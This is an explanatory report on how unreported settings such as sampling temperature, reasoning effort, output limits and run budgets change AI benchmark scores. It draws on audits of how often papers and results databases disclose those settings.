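# Sampling temperature and reasoning budget as unreported settings in AI benchmark comparisons

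## The settings behind a benchmark score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. To score a language model on one, an evaluator needs a harness (the software that sends the tasks to the model and scores the results) and must choose a few settings. These control how the software picks each word of the output, how long the output can be, and how much the model reasons before answering. Many published comparisons report the score without these settings.

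Unreported settings can change a benchmark score a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes results for one model, on one harness, at several levels of reasoning effort, a named setting for how much the model should reason. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low, 38.6% at medium, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at max. A competitor that scored 45% on the same games would beat Astra at medium and lose to it at high. Scores did not always rise with effort. With effort set to "none", Astra got 35.2%, twice its score at low. The max run also cost less than any other. ARC Prize gives one score per level and doesn't report the number of runs, so small differences between neighbouring levels could be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain the 45-point difference between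 low and max.

On ARC Prize's other harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations, the same levels all scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. So the effect of one setting depends on the others. OpenAI had already made a similar point about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the company switched on retained reasoning and summarising. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the company had an obvious interest in the higher one. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, did not dismiss them. According to The Decoder, he granted that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but said he could accept this if the settings and the cost are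 clearly reported.

### How a model's answer is drawn

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, z, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Temperature, written T, enters at that point:

`p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)`

Here p_i is the probability of token i, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens so that the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by T stretches or shrinks the gaps between scores. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0:

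| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 | Tokens left by top-p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 3 |

The leading token is about seven times as likely as the runner-up at T = 0.5, but only 1.6 times as likely at T = 2. Even a small change per token matters in a long answer, which contains thousands of draws, because a token with a 2% chance at each draw will turn up many times.

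The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software usually handles a temperature of 0 by taking the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. At any temperature above 0, the software draws each token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampled decoding.

Two further rules remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With top-k = 2 and T = 1, the example's probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, and the third token can no longer appear.

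Reporting top-p without temperature is not much use, as the last column of the table shows. A top-p of 0.85 leaves one token at T = 0.5, which amounts to greedy decoding at this step, but leaves all three at T = 2. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that applying top-p before top-k can give a different result from applying top-k first, since the software may recompute the probabilities in between.

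An evaluator who doesn't choose a temperature uses the default in their code. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, compared how four popular code libraries implement GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. The default temperature was 0 for API models in EleutherAI's library, 0.5 in OpenAI's simple-evals and Groq's openbench, and 1.0 in the code that OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models.

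Requesting a temperature also doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested 0.5 for every model, but two OpenAI reasoning models accepted only 1.0, and for Kimi K2.5 the gateway did not report the value it applied. DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model says that setting a temperature raises no error and has no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models sitting a graduate economics exam, checked this by sending DeepSeek's R1 the same prompt twice at temperature 0. The two responses differed in reasoning length by roughly 13%. This fits the documentation, but two calls are weak evidence, and small numerical differences might produce some variation even under greedy decoding. A temperature in a methods section is best read as the value the evaluator requested, unless the provider confirms that it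 was applied.

### What a greedy score and a sampled score measure

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of samples. Over many sampled runs, the question contributes an average of 0.6 points to the model's score. Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so the question contributes either 1 point or 0.

A model that answers a question correctly in 60% of samples may get it right or wrong under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding follows the most probable token at each step, which may not lead to the most common answer, because many individually improbable chains of reasoning can reach the same answer. On ten such questions, the model would average six correct under sampling, but a greedy run could get any number from zero to ten.

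A greedy score describes one path per question, while a sampled score describes the model's odds of answering correctly. The gap between them depends on the benchmark and the model. For instance, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that changes in temperature and top-p moved four models' scores on two multiple-choice tests by 0.3 to 1.6 points, and none of these differences were statistically significant.

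Greedy decoding is only partly repeatable, although repeatability is the usual argument for it. Hariri and colleagues explain that numerical precision and the way a server groups requests can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, after which the rest of the reasoning may diverge. Greedy decoding also doesn't show how often the model would answer the question correctly on another attempt, which a user who runs the model at a higher temperature would presumably want to know.

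### One attempt, many attempts, or a vote

Evaluators who sample have to decide how to combine several attempts into one score. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt is correct, averaged over the benchmark's questions. Evaluators can estimate it from one run, or from the mean of k runs, which has less noise from the random draws.

Pass@k for larger k is a different quantity, despite the name: the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a question with success probability p it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k when the attempts are independent. Majority voting is different again. The evaluator collects k answers and submits only the most common one. (Hariri and colleagues prefer "plurality voting", since the winning answer may have less than half of the votes.)

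For the question with a 60% success rate, expected pass@1 is 0.6 no matter how many runs are averaged, and pass@5 is 0.99. A vote over five attempts succeeds with probability 0.68 if the wrong answers all agree, and more often if they differ. But voting lowers the chance of success to 0.32 for a question with a 40% success rate whose wrong answers all agree.

Hariri and colleagues drew 80 responses per question from each of 20 model configurations on 120 competition mathematics problems. The configuration with the best single-response accuracy, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, averaged 75.56% (pass@1). Voting across its responses raised that to 78.33%. At least one of its 80 responses was correct on 91.67% of the problems (pass@80), and all 80 were correct on 43.33%. The model, sampling settings and responses were the same for all four figures, so a table that compared one model's pass@80 with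 another's pass@1 could show a 16-point gap even if the two models were identical.

### How much of a score is chance

Even with every setting fixed, a score on a limited number of questions is uncertain. If a model attempts n questions once each and gets a fraction p right, the standard error of its accuracy is

`SE = sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)`

An accuracy of 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond has a standard error of sqrt(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from about 71% to 83%. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error 1.4 times as large, a little over 4 points.

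Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That spread was not statistically significant, and Epoch saw variation of about the same size when it repeated the same implementation. Prompts and temperature may still affect scores, because 198 questions were too few for the experiment to detect a difference of that size.

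The formula treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones. Averaging repeated runs reduces the random variation in the model's answers, but not the variation due to which questions the benchmark contains. No standard error accounts for a setting that shifts every run's score in the same direction. A benchmark with ten thousand questions would measure Astra's performance at low effort very precisely, but it wouldn't show how Astra performs at higher effort.

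### Effort, budgets and limits

Before giving a final answer, reasoning models generate text, often hidden from the user, to work through the problem. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide calls this text reasoning tokens. Evaluators can influence how much of it a model generates in several ways, and researchers tend to mix these up in papers, partly because "budget" could describe almost all of them.

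| Control | What the evaluator sets | What it covers | Request or hard cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | A named level, such as low, high or max | How much the model reasons, and on some models the rest of the response | Request |
| Thinking budget | A number of tokens | Reasoning tokens only | Often a soft cap |
| Output limit | A number of tokens | One whole response, usually including reasoning | Hard cap |
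| Run budget | Tokens, steps, time or money | An agent's entire attempt at a task | Either, depending on the software |

Reasoning effort is the least precisely defined of these settings. Anthropic describes it in its *Effort* documentation as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". On Claude models, it affects everything in the response, including how many calls the model makes to outside tools. Effort levels have no common scale across vendors, and the same level can mean different things on two models from one vendor. Anthropic tells customers that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as on Claude Sonnet 5.

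The number of thinking tokens a model uses can differ greatly from what its thinking level suggests. In *thinkingLevel*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite listed nine calls of similar difficulty at the low level. Seven used between 100 and about 3,200 thinking tokens, and the other two used nearly 63,000 each. This is an anecdote from an annoyed customer, and perhaps a bug, but an evaluator who recorded only "low" would have missed the difference.

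A thinking budget is a number, but it may not be a strict limit. Google Cloud describes the budget for Gemini 2.5 and earlier models as "a soft upper limit". For Gemini 3 it offers a named thinking level instead, and a request that sets both returns an error. A budget written into the prompt is even weaker, and *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) advises evaluators not to assume that the model will keep to it precisely. Comparisons across vendors often have to match numeric budgets with named levels. The experiment in *API Benchmark Scores* matched Claude budgets of 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 tokens with low, medium and high on GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. This is reasonable, but 4,096 tokens on one model is not necessarily equivalent to "medium" on another.

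The output limit, which OpenAI calls max_output_tokens and Anthropic calls max_tokens, is a hard cap. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking* guide, it covers thinking and reply together, and Claude never generates past it. A response that hits the limit is truncated, meaning that it stops there even if it is unfinished. If the model was still reasoning at that point, the harness receives no answer and will normally mark the question wrong. Raising a very low limit can therefore raise a score without any change in the model. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, going from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 items and harmed none.

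A model set to high effort can reach its output limit before it finishes answering. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash, playing a guessing game at high effort, spent 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning on a single call and reached its 64,000-token limit before completing the visible answer. Raising the limit did not help, because the reasoning grew to fill it. The researchers ran the model at medium effort instead, and it outperformed both of its rivals, which ran at high effort.

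Run budgets apply to agents, meaning models that act over many steps through a scaffold, the software that gives them tools. An output limit applies to each request separately, so it cannot bound a whole run. The word "budget" covers two different mechanisms. Anthropic's *Task budgets* feature shows Claude a running countdown of the tokens left for the task, so that the model can pace itself and wrap up. Both tool results and generated text count against the budget. Anthropic calls it "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and Claude may exceed it. A Docker agent tool instead lets the user set ceilings on cost, tokens or time, and stops the run when it crosses one. Two papers could both report "a budget of 100,000 tokens per task" even though one model was shown a countdown and the other was stopped mid-action at the limit.

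### Undisclosed settings and different settings

A reader comparing two scores can face two separate problems. The report may omit a setting, so nobody can tell whether it was the same for both models, or it may state the setting but give different values for each model.

Benchmarks often use different settings for different models deliberately. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, follows each developer's recommendations for its own model. It used temperature 1.0 for the Gemini, GPT and GPT-OSS families and 0.6 for the rest, with medium effort for GPT-5 and the provider's default thinking for Claude. *GTAGym* (2026), a benchmark built on video-game tasks, holds the temperature at 0.7 and the output limit at 32,768 tokens for every model, but runs GPT-6 Astra at high effort, Qwen3.8-27B at xhigh and Kimi K3 at max. Neither comparison uses the same stated settings for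 every model, but a reader can see what differs and consider whether it could explain the gap in scores. Someone with an API key can also test this by rerunning a model at another level.

That check is impossible when a setting is undisclosed, and a setting reported only as "default" falls between disclosed and undisclosed. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, set low effort for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 and left every other model's reasoning configuration at the provider's default. The paper disclosed this, which many do not, but "default" refers to a value that the provider chooses and can change. Under Anthropic's defaults, for example, a request that omits effort runs at high on Claude Opus 5 and at medium on Claude Opus 5.5. An evaluator who compared the two with identical code, without setting effort, would test the newer model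 one level lower than the old one.

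## How often reports leave the settings out

A setting missing from a results table may be reported in the table's footnotes, the paper's appendix or the code repository. For a developer's own scores, it may be in the system card, a technical document released with the model. Leaderboards may have a separate page of notes on their methods. A reader would need to check these places before calling a setting undisclosed.

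Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, searched papers and repositories in this way and found the details scattered. For SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software, the statement about greedy decoding was in an appendix. The repository READMEs for OSWorld and MLE-bench, two agent benchmarks, had more on the environment and how to run it than the papers, while for Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, the paper had more than the repository.

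Repositories also change after a paper comes out. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after seeing two reports whose scores on the 500-task SWE-bench Verified were about ten points apart for nominally the same model. They spent an afternoon on the reports and the repository and still weren't sure which number to cite. One score came from the official scaffold and the other from a different one. The maintainers had since retagged the official scaffold, so the version at the time was hard to recover. If a report gives the date of the run, a reader who checks the code should look for the version from that date.

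If a report names its harness but no temperature, the harness's default is the natural guess, though the evaluator may have changed it.

### Blank fields in the results databases

The largest counts of missing settings come from two linked projects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format for evaluation results and a public repository that uses it. Contributors add results from leaderboards, papers and evaluation software logs, and by May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) took their run data from this repository, matched up different names for the same model or benchmark, and flagged empty fields. Their corpus had 101,955 results from 30 organisations.

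They counted triples, each made up of a model, a benchmark and a metric. Of 50,461 triples, 95.6% had no reported output limit and 93.9% had no reported temperature, and 96.5% lacked at least one of the fields that Reuel and colleagues treat as the minimum for rerunning an evaluation. At least 93% of the triples must therefore have lacked both temperature and output limit. Reporting was worse for agent benchmarks, where every triple lacked both the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits. A run budget would presumably be listed under the evaluation limits.

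For an ordinary benchmark, a record needs to include only the temperature and the output limit to pass. It can omit top-p, the number of runs and the reasoning effort, even though changing the reasoning effort moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 45 points.

For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, the corpus had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. On average, the developers' records had 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, and the outside evaluators' records had 16.6%. Reuel and colleagues conclude that the gap is worse when developers report their own results. They may well be right, but the difference could also come from how results enter the database. When someone runs a standard harness and uploads the log, conversion software can copy the temperature automatically. Developers' scores more often come from published tables, so someone has to find the temperature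 in a footnote and type it in. If outside evaluators' results arrive as logs more often, their records will be fuller even if developers publish just as much.

This problem affects the other figures as well, because a blank field means only that the database has no value for the setting, and the evaluator may still have published one. Batzner and colleagues allow incomplete records on purpose, because a stricter rule would shut out most existing results. Reuel and colleagues call the gaps "properties of the public reporting record" and expect any platform that uses the same sources to show them. But a person who opened the appendix might fill some of them. Searching the original publications for the values missing from a random sample of blank records would show how many.

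A blank setting is still a problem for anyone who relies on the database, because there is rarely a second report to consult. Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. Developer-only results made up 15.1% on agentic benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. This is unfortunate because agentic benchmarks also have the most settings to get wrong.

Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for sampling noise, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Others may come from different settings, but readers can't tell the two apart when the settings aren't reported.

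Finding out why two published scores disagree can take real effort. Batzner and colleagues cite published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The weights were the same in both cases, and researchers at Hugging Face eventually traced the 15-point difference to different evaluation harnesses.

### What developers publish with their own scores

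Developers describe some of their methods, but the methods change between releases, and the descriptions seldom include the values needed for a database entry.

Anthropic, for example, has changed its setup for SWE-bench Verified several times. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it used 489 of the 500 tasks and gave the model a planning tool and tools for running commands and editing files. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 tasks, dropped the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It apparently kept this setup for Opus 4.5 and averaged five trials. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials. For Opus 4.7, it went back to five trials and used maximum reasoning effort and default sampling settings.

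Turning reasoning on matters much more than going from five trials to 25, because it can change the expected score, while the extra trials only shrink the noise from random draws by a factor of about 2.2. So a reader who compares Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's table is probably seeing the combined effect of a new model and a new setting, and can't separate the two using the table.

OpenAI's reporting has been more consistent. From o3-mini until it retired the benchmark, OpenAI used a fixed subset of 477 tasks, and where it described its method, it averaged four trials. Its scores are therefore easier to compare with each other than with Anthropic's. The subset omits only 23 of the 500 tasks, which limits its effect on scores. A model that solved 80% of the 477 would score between 76.3% and 80.9% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. If OpenAI left out tasks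 that were unusually hard or impossible to run, the full score would be near the bottom of that range.

Google published few details with Gemini 2.5, but has since released a separate methodology document with its models. For Gemini 3, its SWE-bench Verified score is the average of ten trials run through the public API with three tools.

Changes in voting rules are more serious than changes in the number of averaged trials, although a footnote may describe both in similar words. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, OpenAI reported majority votes over 64 attempts for o1 and over eight for o3. By GPT-5, it seems to have dropped the vote and added tools. Suppose a model gets a question right in 60% of attempts, its wrong answers all agree, and a coin flip settles any tie. A vote over eight attempts then succeeds 71% of the time, and a vote over 64 succeeds about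 95% of the time. An unchanged model would therefore seem to get worse on this question if the developer moved from 64 votes to eight.

OpenAI warned in a footnote that the GPT-5 results should not be compared directly with results from models without tool access. Readers who see only the bar chart, or the numbers copied into another table, miss this warning.

Much of this may have innocent causes. Teams are busy in the weeks before a launch, and one that planned ten trials but lost some to a server fault might sensibly report the rest. Developers also have a fair argument for letting each model use the tools it was trained with. But readers are still comparing numbers produced in different ways.

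These notes also help explain how developers could score 0.0% in the database. "Default sampling settings" gives some information but no temperature, and "maximum effort" doesn't specify an output limit, so even a diligent contributor reading the system card would have had to leave those two fields blank.

### What researchers state in their papers

Audits that read the papers themselves avoid the problem of lost footnotes. The biggest is *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), which searched a large index of academic work for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and kept 18,574 that tested a named language model on an applied task. Medicine was the biggest of the five named fields, and the others were law, education, coding and scientific reasoning. An LLM, DeepSeek V4 Flash, extracted the details from each title and abstract, and the paper reports running it at temperature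 0 with the highest reasoning effort. Machine-readable full text was also available for 4,766 of the papers.

Among papers on models that can reason, 2.2% of abstracts (23 of 1,044) and 21.2% of full texts (111 of 524, 95% interval 17.9% to 24.9%) stated whether reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor made the abstract figure their headline measure and had registered in advance that a rate of 50% or more would count against their thesis. That seems an odd test, because abstracts are short and hardly anyone would expect them to include a configuration. The full-text figure is more useful, but it is still poor, since about four in five of these papers did not state whether the model was reasoning.

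Stating that reasoning was on discloses much less than stating how much of it the model was allowed. Astra, for example, had reasoning on at both low and max effort. Gringras and Salahshoor coded thinking effort as a separate item. They report that disclosure rates for the items they coded in full texts ranged from 5.6% for tool use to 71.9% for prompting strategy, and the rate for thinking effort presumably falls within that range. It is probably below 21.2%, since a paper that names an effort level has in effect also disclosed that reasoning was on.

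Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18%) stated every configuration item that applied to the model they tested. The share was 0.60% for papers from 2023 and 3.00% for those from 2026, so reporting may be improving.

Reporting "default settings" can be useless without the date of the evaluation, because readers need to know which defaults applied that day. Of the full texts, 18.4% gave the date. The rate was 28% in medicine and 5% in coding.

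The audit has several weaknesses. Full texts were available for only about a quarter of the papers, and these may not be typical. In the two subject areas where Gringras and Salahshoor checked their coverage, their keyword search caught roughly 60% of the eligible papers. An LLM did the coding, and although two humans coded a validation sample, an LLM settled their disagreements under one author's direction. The corpus consists largely of applied studies, such as doctors testing a chatbot on exam questions, so its rates may not apply to papers by benchmark developers.

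In a small audit, Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older static ones, such as the knowledge test MMLU and the programming test HumanEval. For each paper, one auditor gave "inference settings" a score of 1 (disclosed), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (absent). Only WebArena and AgentBench got a 1. Nine papers got 0.5, and GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, got 0. The papers commonly reported temperature, often as "greedy" or "temperature 0", but usually left out the limit on tokens per task, the random seed, the inference software and the date of the run.

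Two of the scores are hard to reconcile. The AgentBench paper got full marks for reporting a temperature of 0 and one evaluation per model, though it gives no seed, inference software or date. The SWE-bench paper reports nearly the same information, greedy decoding and one patch per task, but got half marks because it does not name the inference software for an open model. Under the written rules, a paper must name its sampling method and number of attempts to count as disclosed, and SWE-bench seems to meet that standard. The number of papers with full marks would rise from two to three if SWE-bench moved up, or fall to one if AgentBench moved down. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call AgentBench borderline and say that a second auditor could legitimately change two or three cells.

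For OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor worked from the abstract and the repository because a web conversion of each paper had failed. The audit could therefore have missed settings disclosed elsewhere in those papers, since the SWE-bench team's decoding method was in an appendix. The audit also has no data on reasoning effort, which isn't on its list of inference settings.

There is less evidence on run budgets. None of the eight agent papers reported how many tokens, how much money or how much time inference took. AgentBench came closest, with an approximate number of model calls, and it also gave a maximum of 8 to 35 turns depending on the environment. Stopping rules of this kind were part of a broader field on the harness, and no agent paper got full marks on that field. The main reason was that none of them identified the exact software image of the test environment, so the harness scores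 don't show how many papers left out the budget.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited a different kind of evaluation, in which one language model grades the answers of others. Anand reports on six disclosures: the judge's name, the judge's version, the number of items, the uncertainty, the order in which the judge saw the answers, and whether the researchers repeated the evaluation. None of these is a sampling setting, so the audit does not show how often researchers disclose the judge's temperature.

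Only 19.8% of the papers stated whether the evaluation had been repeated, so readers of the rest can't tell whether a score came from one lucky run or an average of ten. Anand calls this figure an upper bound, because the coding also counted papers that repeated calls only to swap the order of the answers. In a 30-paper check, a blind human coder agreed closely with the automated coding on this item. It is less clear how many papers the percentage is based on, because the text refers to 227 and the caption of the results table to 92.

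The number of runs a paper reports can also be wrong. In Anand's experiment, the service that passed requests to the models at first returned stored copies of earlier responses for 99.8% of the repeat calls. The judges looked perfectly consistent until the copies were detected from their response identifiers. A researcher who had not logged those identifiers could have reported three runs in good faith after doing only one.

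### Why the rates disagree

The published rates look contradictory, particularly for temperature, mostly because each group counted different things. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, an article about the Every Eval Ever project, says model providers disclosed settings such as temperature "less than 25% of the time". Reuel and colleagues, who use data from the same project, found temperature reported in about 6% of triples. Gringras and Salahshoor, however, write that temperature and sampling settings are "reported consistently".

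| Source | What counts as stated | Rate | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues | A temperature in the database record | 6.1% | 50,461 triples |
| Reuel and colleagues | An output limit in the database record | 4.4% | 50,461 triples |
| Batzner and colleagues | A temperature in the database record | 23% | 31 formats, each with equal weight |
| Gringras and Salahshoor | Reasoning on or off, in the full text | 21.2% | 524 papers |
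| Gringras and Salahshoor | Reasoning on or off, in the abstract | 2.2% | 1,044 papers |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Sampling method and number of attempts, in the paper or repository | 2 of 12 | Benchmark papers |
| Anand | Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% | Papers with LLM judges |

IBM's "less than 25%" comes from the 23% that Batzner and colleagues report, which is an average over formats. They calculated how often each of the 31 formats in the repository included a temperature and then took the mean, so a format with a hundred results counted as much as one with fifty thousand. This average can differ greatly from the share of results that include a temperature. In a hypothetical repository where seven formats always recorded temperature and the other 24 never did, the average over formats would be 23%. But if those seven formats supplied only 6% of the results, only 6% of the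 results would have a temperature.

Batzner and colleagues' figures for another field, the platform on which the model ran, are direct evidence that the weighting matters this much. The platform was present in 27% of cases when each format had equal weight, but in 2% of individual results.

IBM Research gives the 2% for the platform and the "less than 25%" for temperature in one sentence, although the two were counted differently. A reader would conclude that providers disclose temperature about ten times as often as the platform. When both are counted the same way, with each format given equal weight, the rates are 23% and 27%. The article also attributes the omissions to "model providers", but the repository includes results from academics, leaderboard operators and volunteers. Some values may also have been lost when a contributor copied a table.

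The claim in *Frontier Lag* is harder to interpret because it gives no percentage. The passage compares papers from different years, so "consistently" might mean that most papers report temperature, or only that the rate has stayed about the same over time. The twelve-paper audit gives some support to the first reading, at least for people who build benchmarks. Evidence from medical papers points the other way. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues (2025) of 159 papers in leading medical journals, which found that 96.9% gave the model version but only 15.1% met a checklist item on stochasticity, the randomness in a model's output. That item is not identical to temperature, but papers that reliably reported temperature would probably have met it more often.

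Most likely, benchmark papers often give a temperature, applied papers do so much less reliably, and the value then tends to be left out when results are copied into a leaderboard or database. Nobody has measured how much of the loss happens at that last step. The 6% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often a reader will find the temperature in the database, but it is a poor guide to how often the evaluator published it.

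Reasoning settings are less likely to turn up in an appendix, because the 21.2% figure already comes from full texts, and it covers only whether reasoning was on. A reader who finds no effort level in a paper's methods section can check the repository and then, if the gap in scores matters, write to the researchers.

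## Greedy decoding, a shared temperature or the vendor's recommended one

An evaluator comparing several models can decode greedily, run every model at the same temperature above 0, or run each model at the temperature its developer recommends. Evaluators use all three methods, which can produce different scores. When a report doesn't mention temperature, the reader has to guess what it was.

### What an unstated temperature probably was

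The best clue to an unreported temperature is the software. Evaluation code often sends a temperature with each request, and that value normally takes priority. Otherwise, the API or the inference engine (the software that runs the model's weights) uses its own default. La Rosa (2026) looked up several of these defaults in July 2026 for *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*. OpenAI's chat-completions API and Anthropic's Messages API used 1.0. llama.cpp, an engine many people use to run open models on their own computers, used 0.8. The configuration file that comes with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, set 0.6.

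Epoch AI found that libraries' default temperatures for GPQA-Diamond were 0, 0.5 and 1.0. If a paper reports a GPQA-Diamond score for Llama 3.1 8B without giving the temperature, the run could have used 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, depending on which code the evaluator downloaded and where the model ran.

Defaults can also include rules that remove unlikely tokens. The llama.cpp server by default applies a top-k of 40, a top-p of 0.95 and a min-p of 0.05, which removes tokens less than 5% as likely as the most likely one. La Rosa had to name the intended rule in each request to keep the server from applying the others.

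Some commercial models don't let the evaluator set the temperature. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) tested 20 models for *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* and aimed for a temperature of 0 throughout, but Claude Opus 4.8 rejected sampling parameters, so its answers presumably came from whatever setting Anthropic uses internally. As noted earlier, some OpenAI and DeepSeek reasoning models don't apply a requested temperature either, so a reported temperature of 0 can be accurate for the open models in a table but not for the best-known ones.

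Without other evidence, a sensible guess for an unreported temperature is 1.0 for a recent reasoning model behind a commercial API and 0 for an API model tested with EleutherAI's library. For an open model that the evaluator ran locally, a value between 0.6 and 0.8 is plausible. These guesses are too uncertain to support a conclusion.

### What developers recommend

Developers recommend quite different values, as the table below shows. La Rosa reports the values for Mistral and Llama, and Panthi and colleagues report the one for MiniMax. The Qwen3 value comes from *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026). The last row shows the recommendations followed for the Soohak mathematics benchmark.

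| Model or family | Temperature | Form of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's instruct models | 0.15 | Suggestion in the model cards |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6 | Default in the model's configuration file |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 | Developer's recommendation |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.0 | Developer's recommendation |
| Gemini, GPT and gpt-oss families | 1.0 | Developers' recommendations |

These temperature differences can change token probabilities substantially. If two tokens have scores that differ by 1, the higher-scoring token is exp(1/T) times as likely as the other at temperature T. This ratio is about 790 at T = 0.15, five at 0.6 and just under three at 1.0. Mistral's suggested 0.15 is therefore close to greedy decoding, while the 1.0 recommended for Gemini and GPT leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged.

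Greedy decoding can trap a reasoning model in a loop, which gives developers a reason to advise against it. Training may give them another. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a reasoning model, has the model sample many answers and rewards the good ones, so developers have mostly improved and observed the model's behaviour under sampling. They may also have tried several temperatures and recommended the one with the best benchmark scores.

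A vendor's recommended temperature applies to a particular release and may not suit a modified copy. Hermes-3-8B has the same base model as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B but different later training. When La Rosa raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test, Hermes lost 19 points and Meta's version lost 38. An evaluator who runs a fine-tuned or compressed version at the original developer's setting assumes that the best temperature hasn't changed.

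### Why greedy decoding makes reasoning models loop

A language model bases each token on the text so far, and text that has already repeated itself makes another repetition more likely. For example, a reasoning model might write that a step may be wrong, check it, and then write the same thing again in the same words. After a few rounds, the token that continues the repeated passage may be the most probable one at every point. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the loop can continue until the response reaches its output limit.

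Sampling can break the loop, but the chance that it does depends on the settings. Suppose one pass through the loop takes 200 tokens, and at each token the model assigns 99.5% probability to continuing the loop and 0.5% to a single token that would escape it. At T = 1, the chance of escaping during one pass is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. At T = 0.6, the probability of the escape token falls to roughly 0.015%, and the chance of escaping to 3% per pass. Adding a top-p of 0.95 removes the escape token altogether.

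Settings such as a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95 therefore help little once a model is stuck repeating itself. They probably help more when the repetition has just begun and other continuations are still reasonably likely.

Alimaskina and colleagues compared greedy decoding with a temperature of 0.6 on two Qwen3 reasoning models compressed to 2 bits per weight, instead of the usual 16. They limited each response to about 32,000 tokens and counted it as looping if any sequence of 20 tokens appeared at least four times within 1,024 tokens.

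| 2-bit model | Temperature | Accuracy | Responses with loops | Responses that hit the limit | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 60.6% | 28.8% | 26.2% | 10,248 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 65.0% | 18.0% | 13.2% | 7,325 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 16.0% | 94.6% | 98.0% | 30,140 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 17.2% | 90.2% | 93.4% | 28,814 |

The benchmark is presumably MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, because the accuracies at 0.6 match the paper's results on it. With one run per setting, the larger model's 4.4-point gain in accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points if the runs are treated as independent, so it could be luck. The 10.8-point fall in looping, with a standard error of about 2.7 points, is much harder to explain that way.

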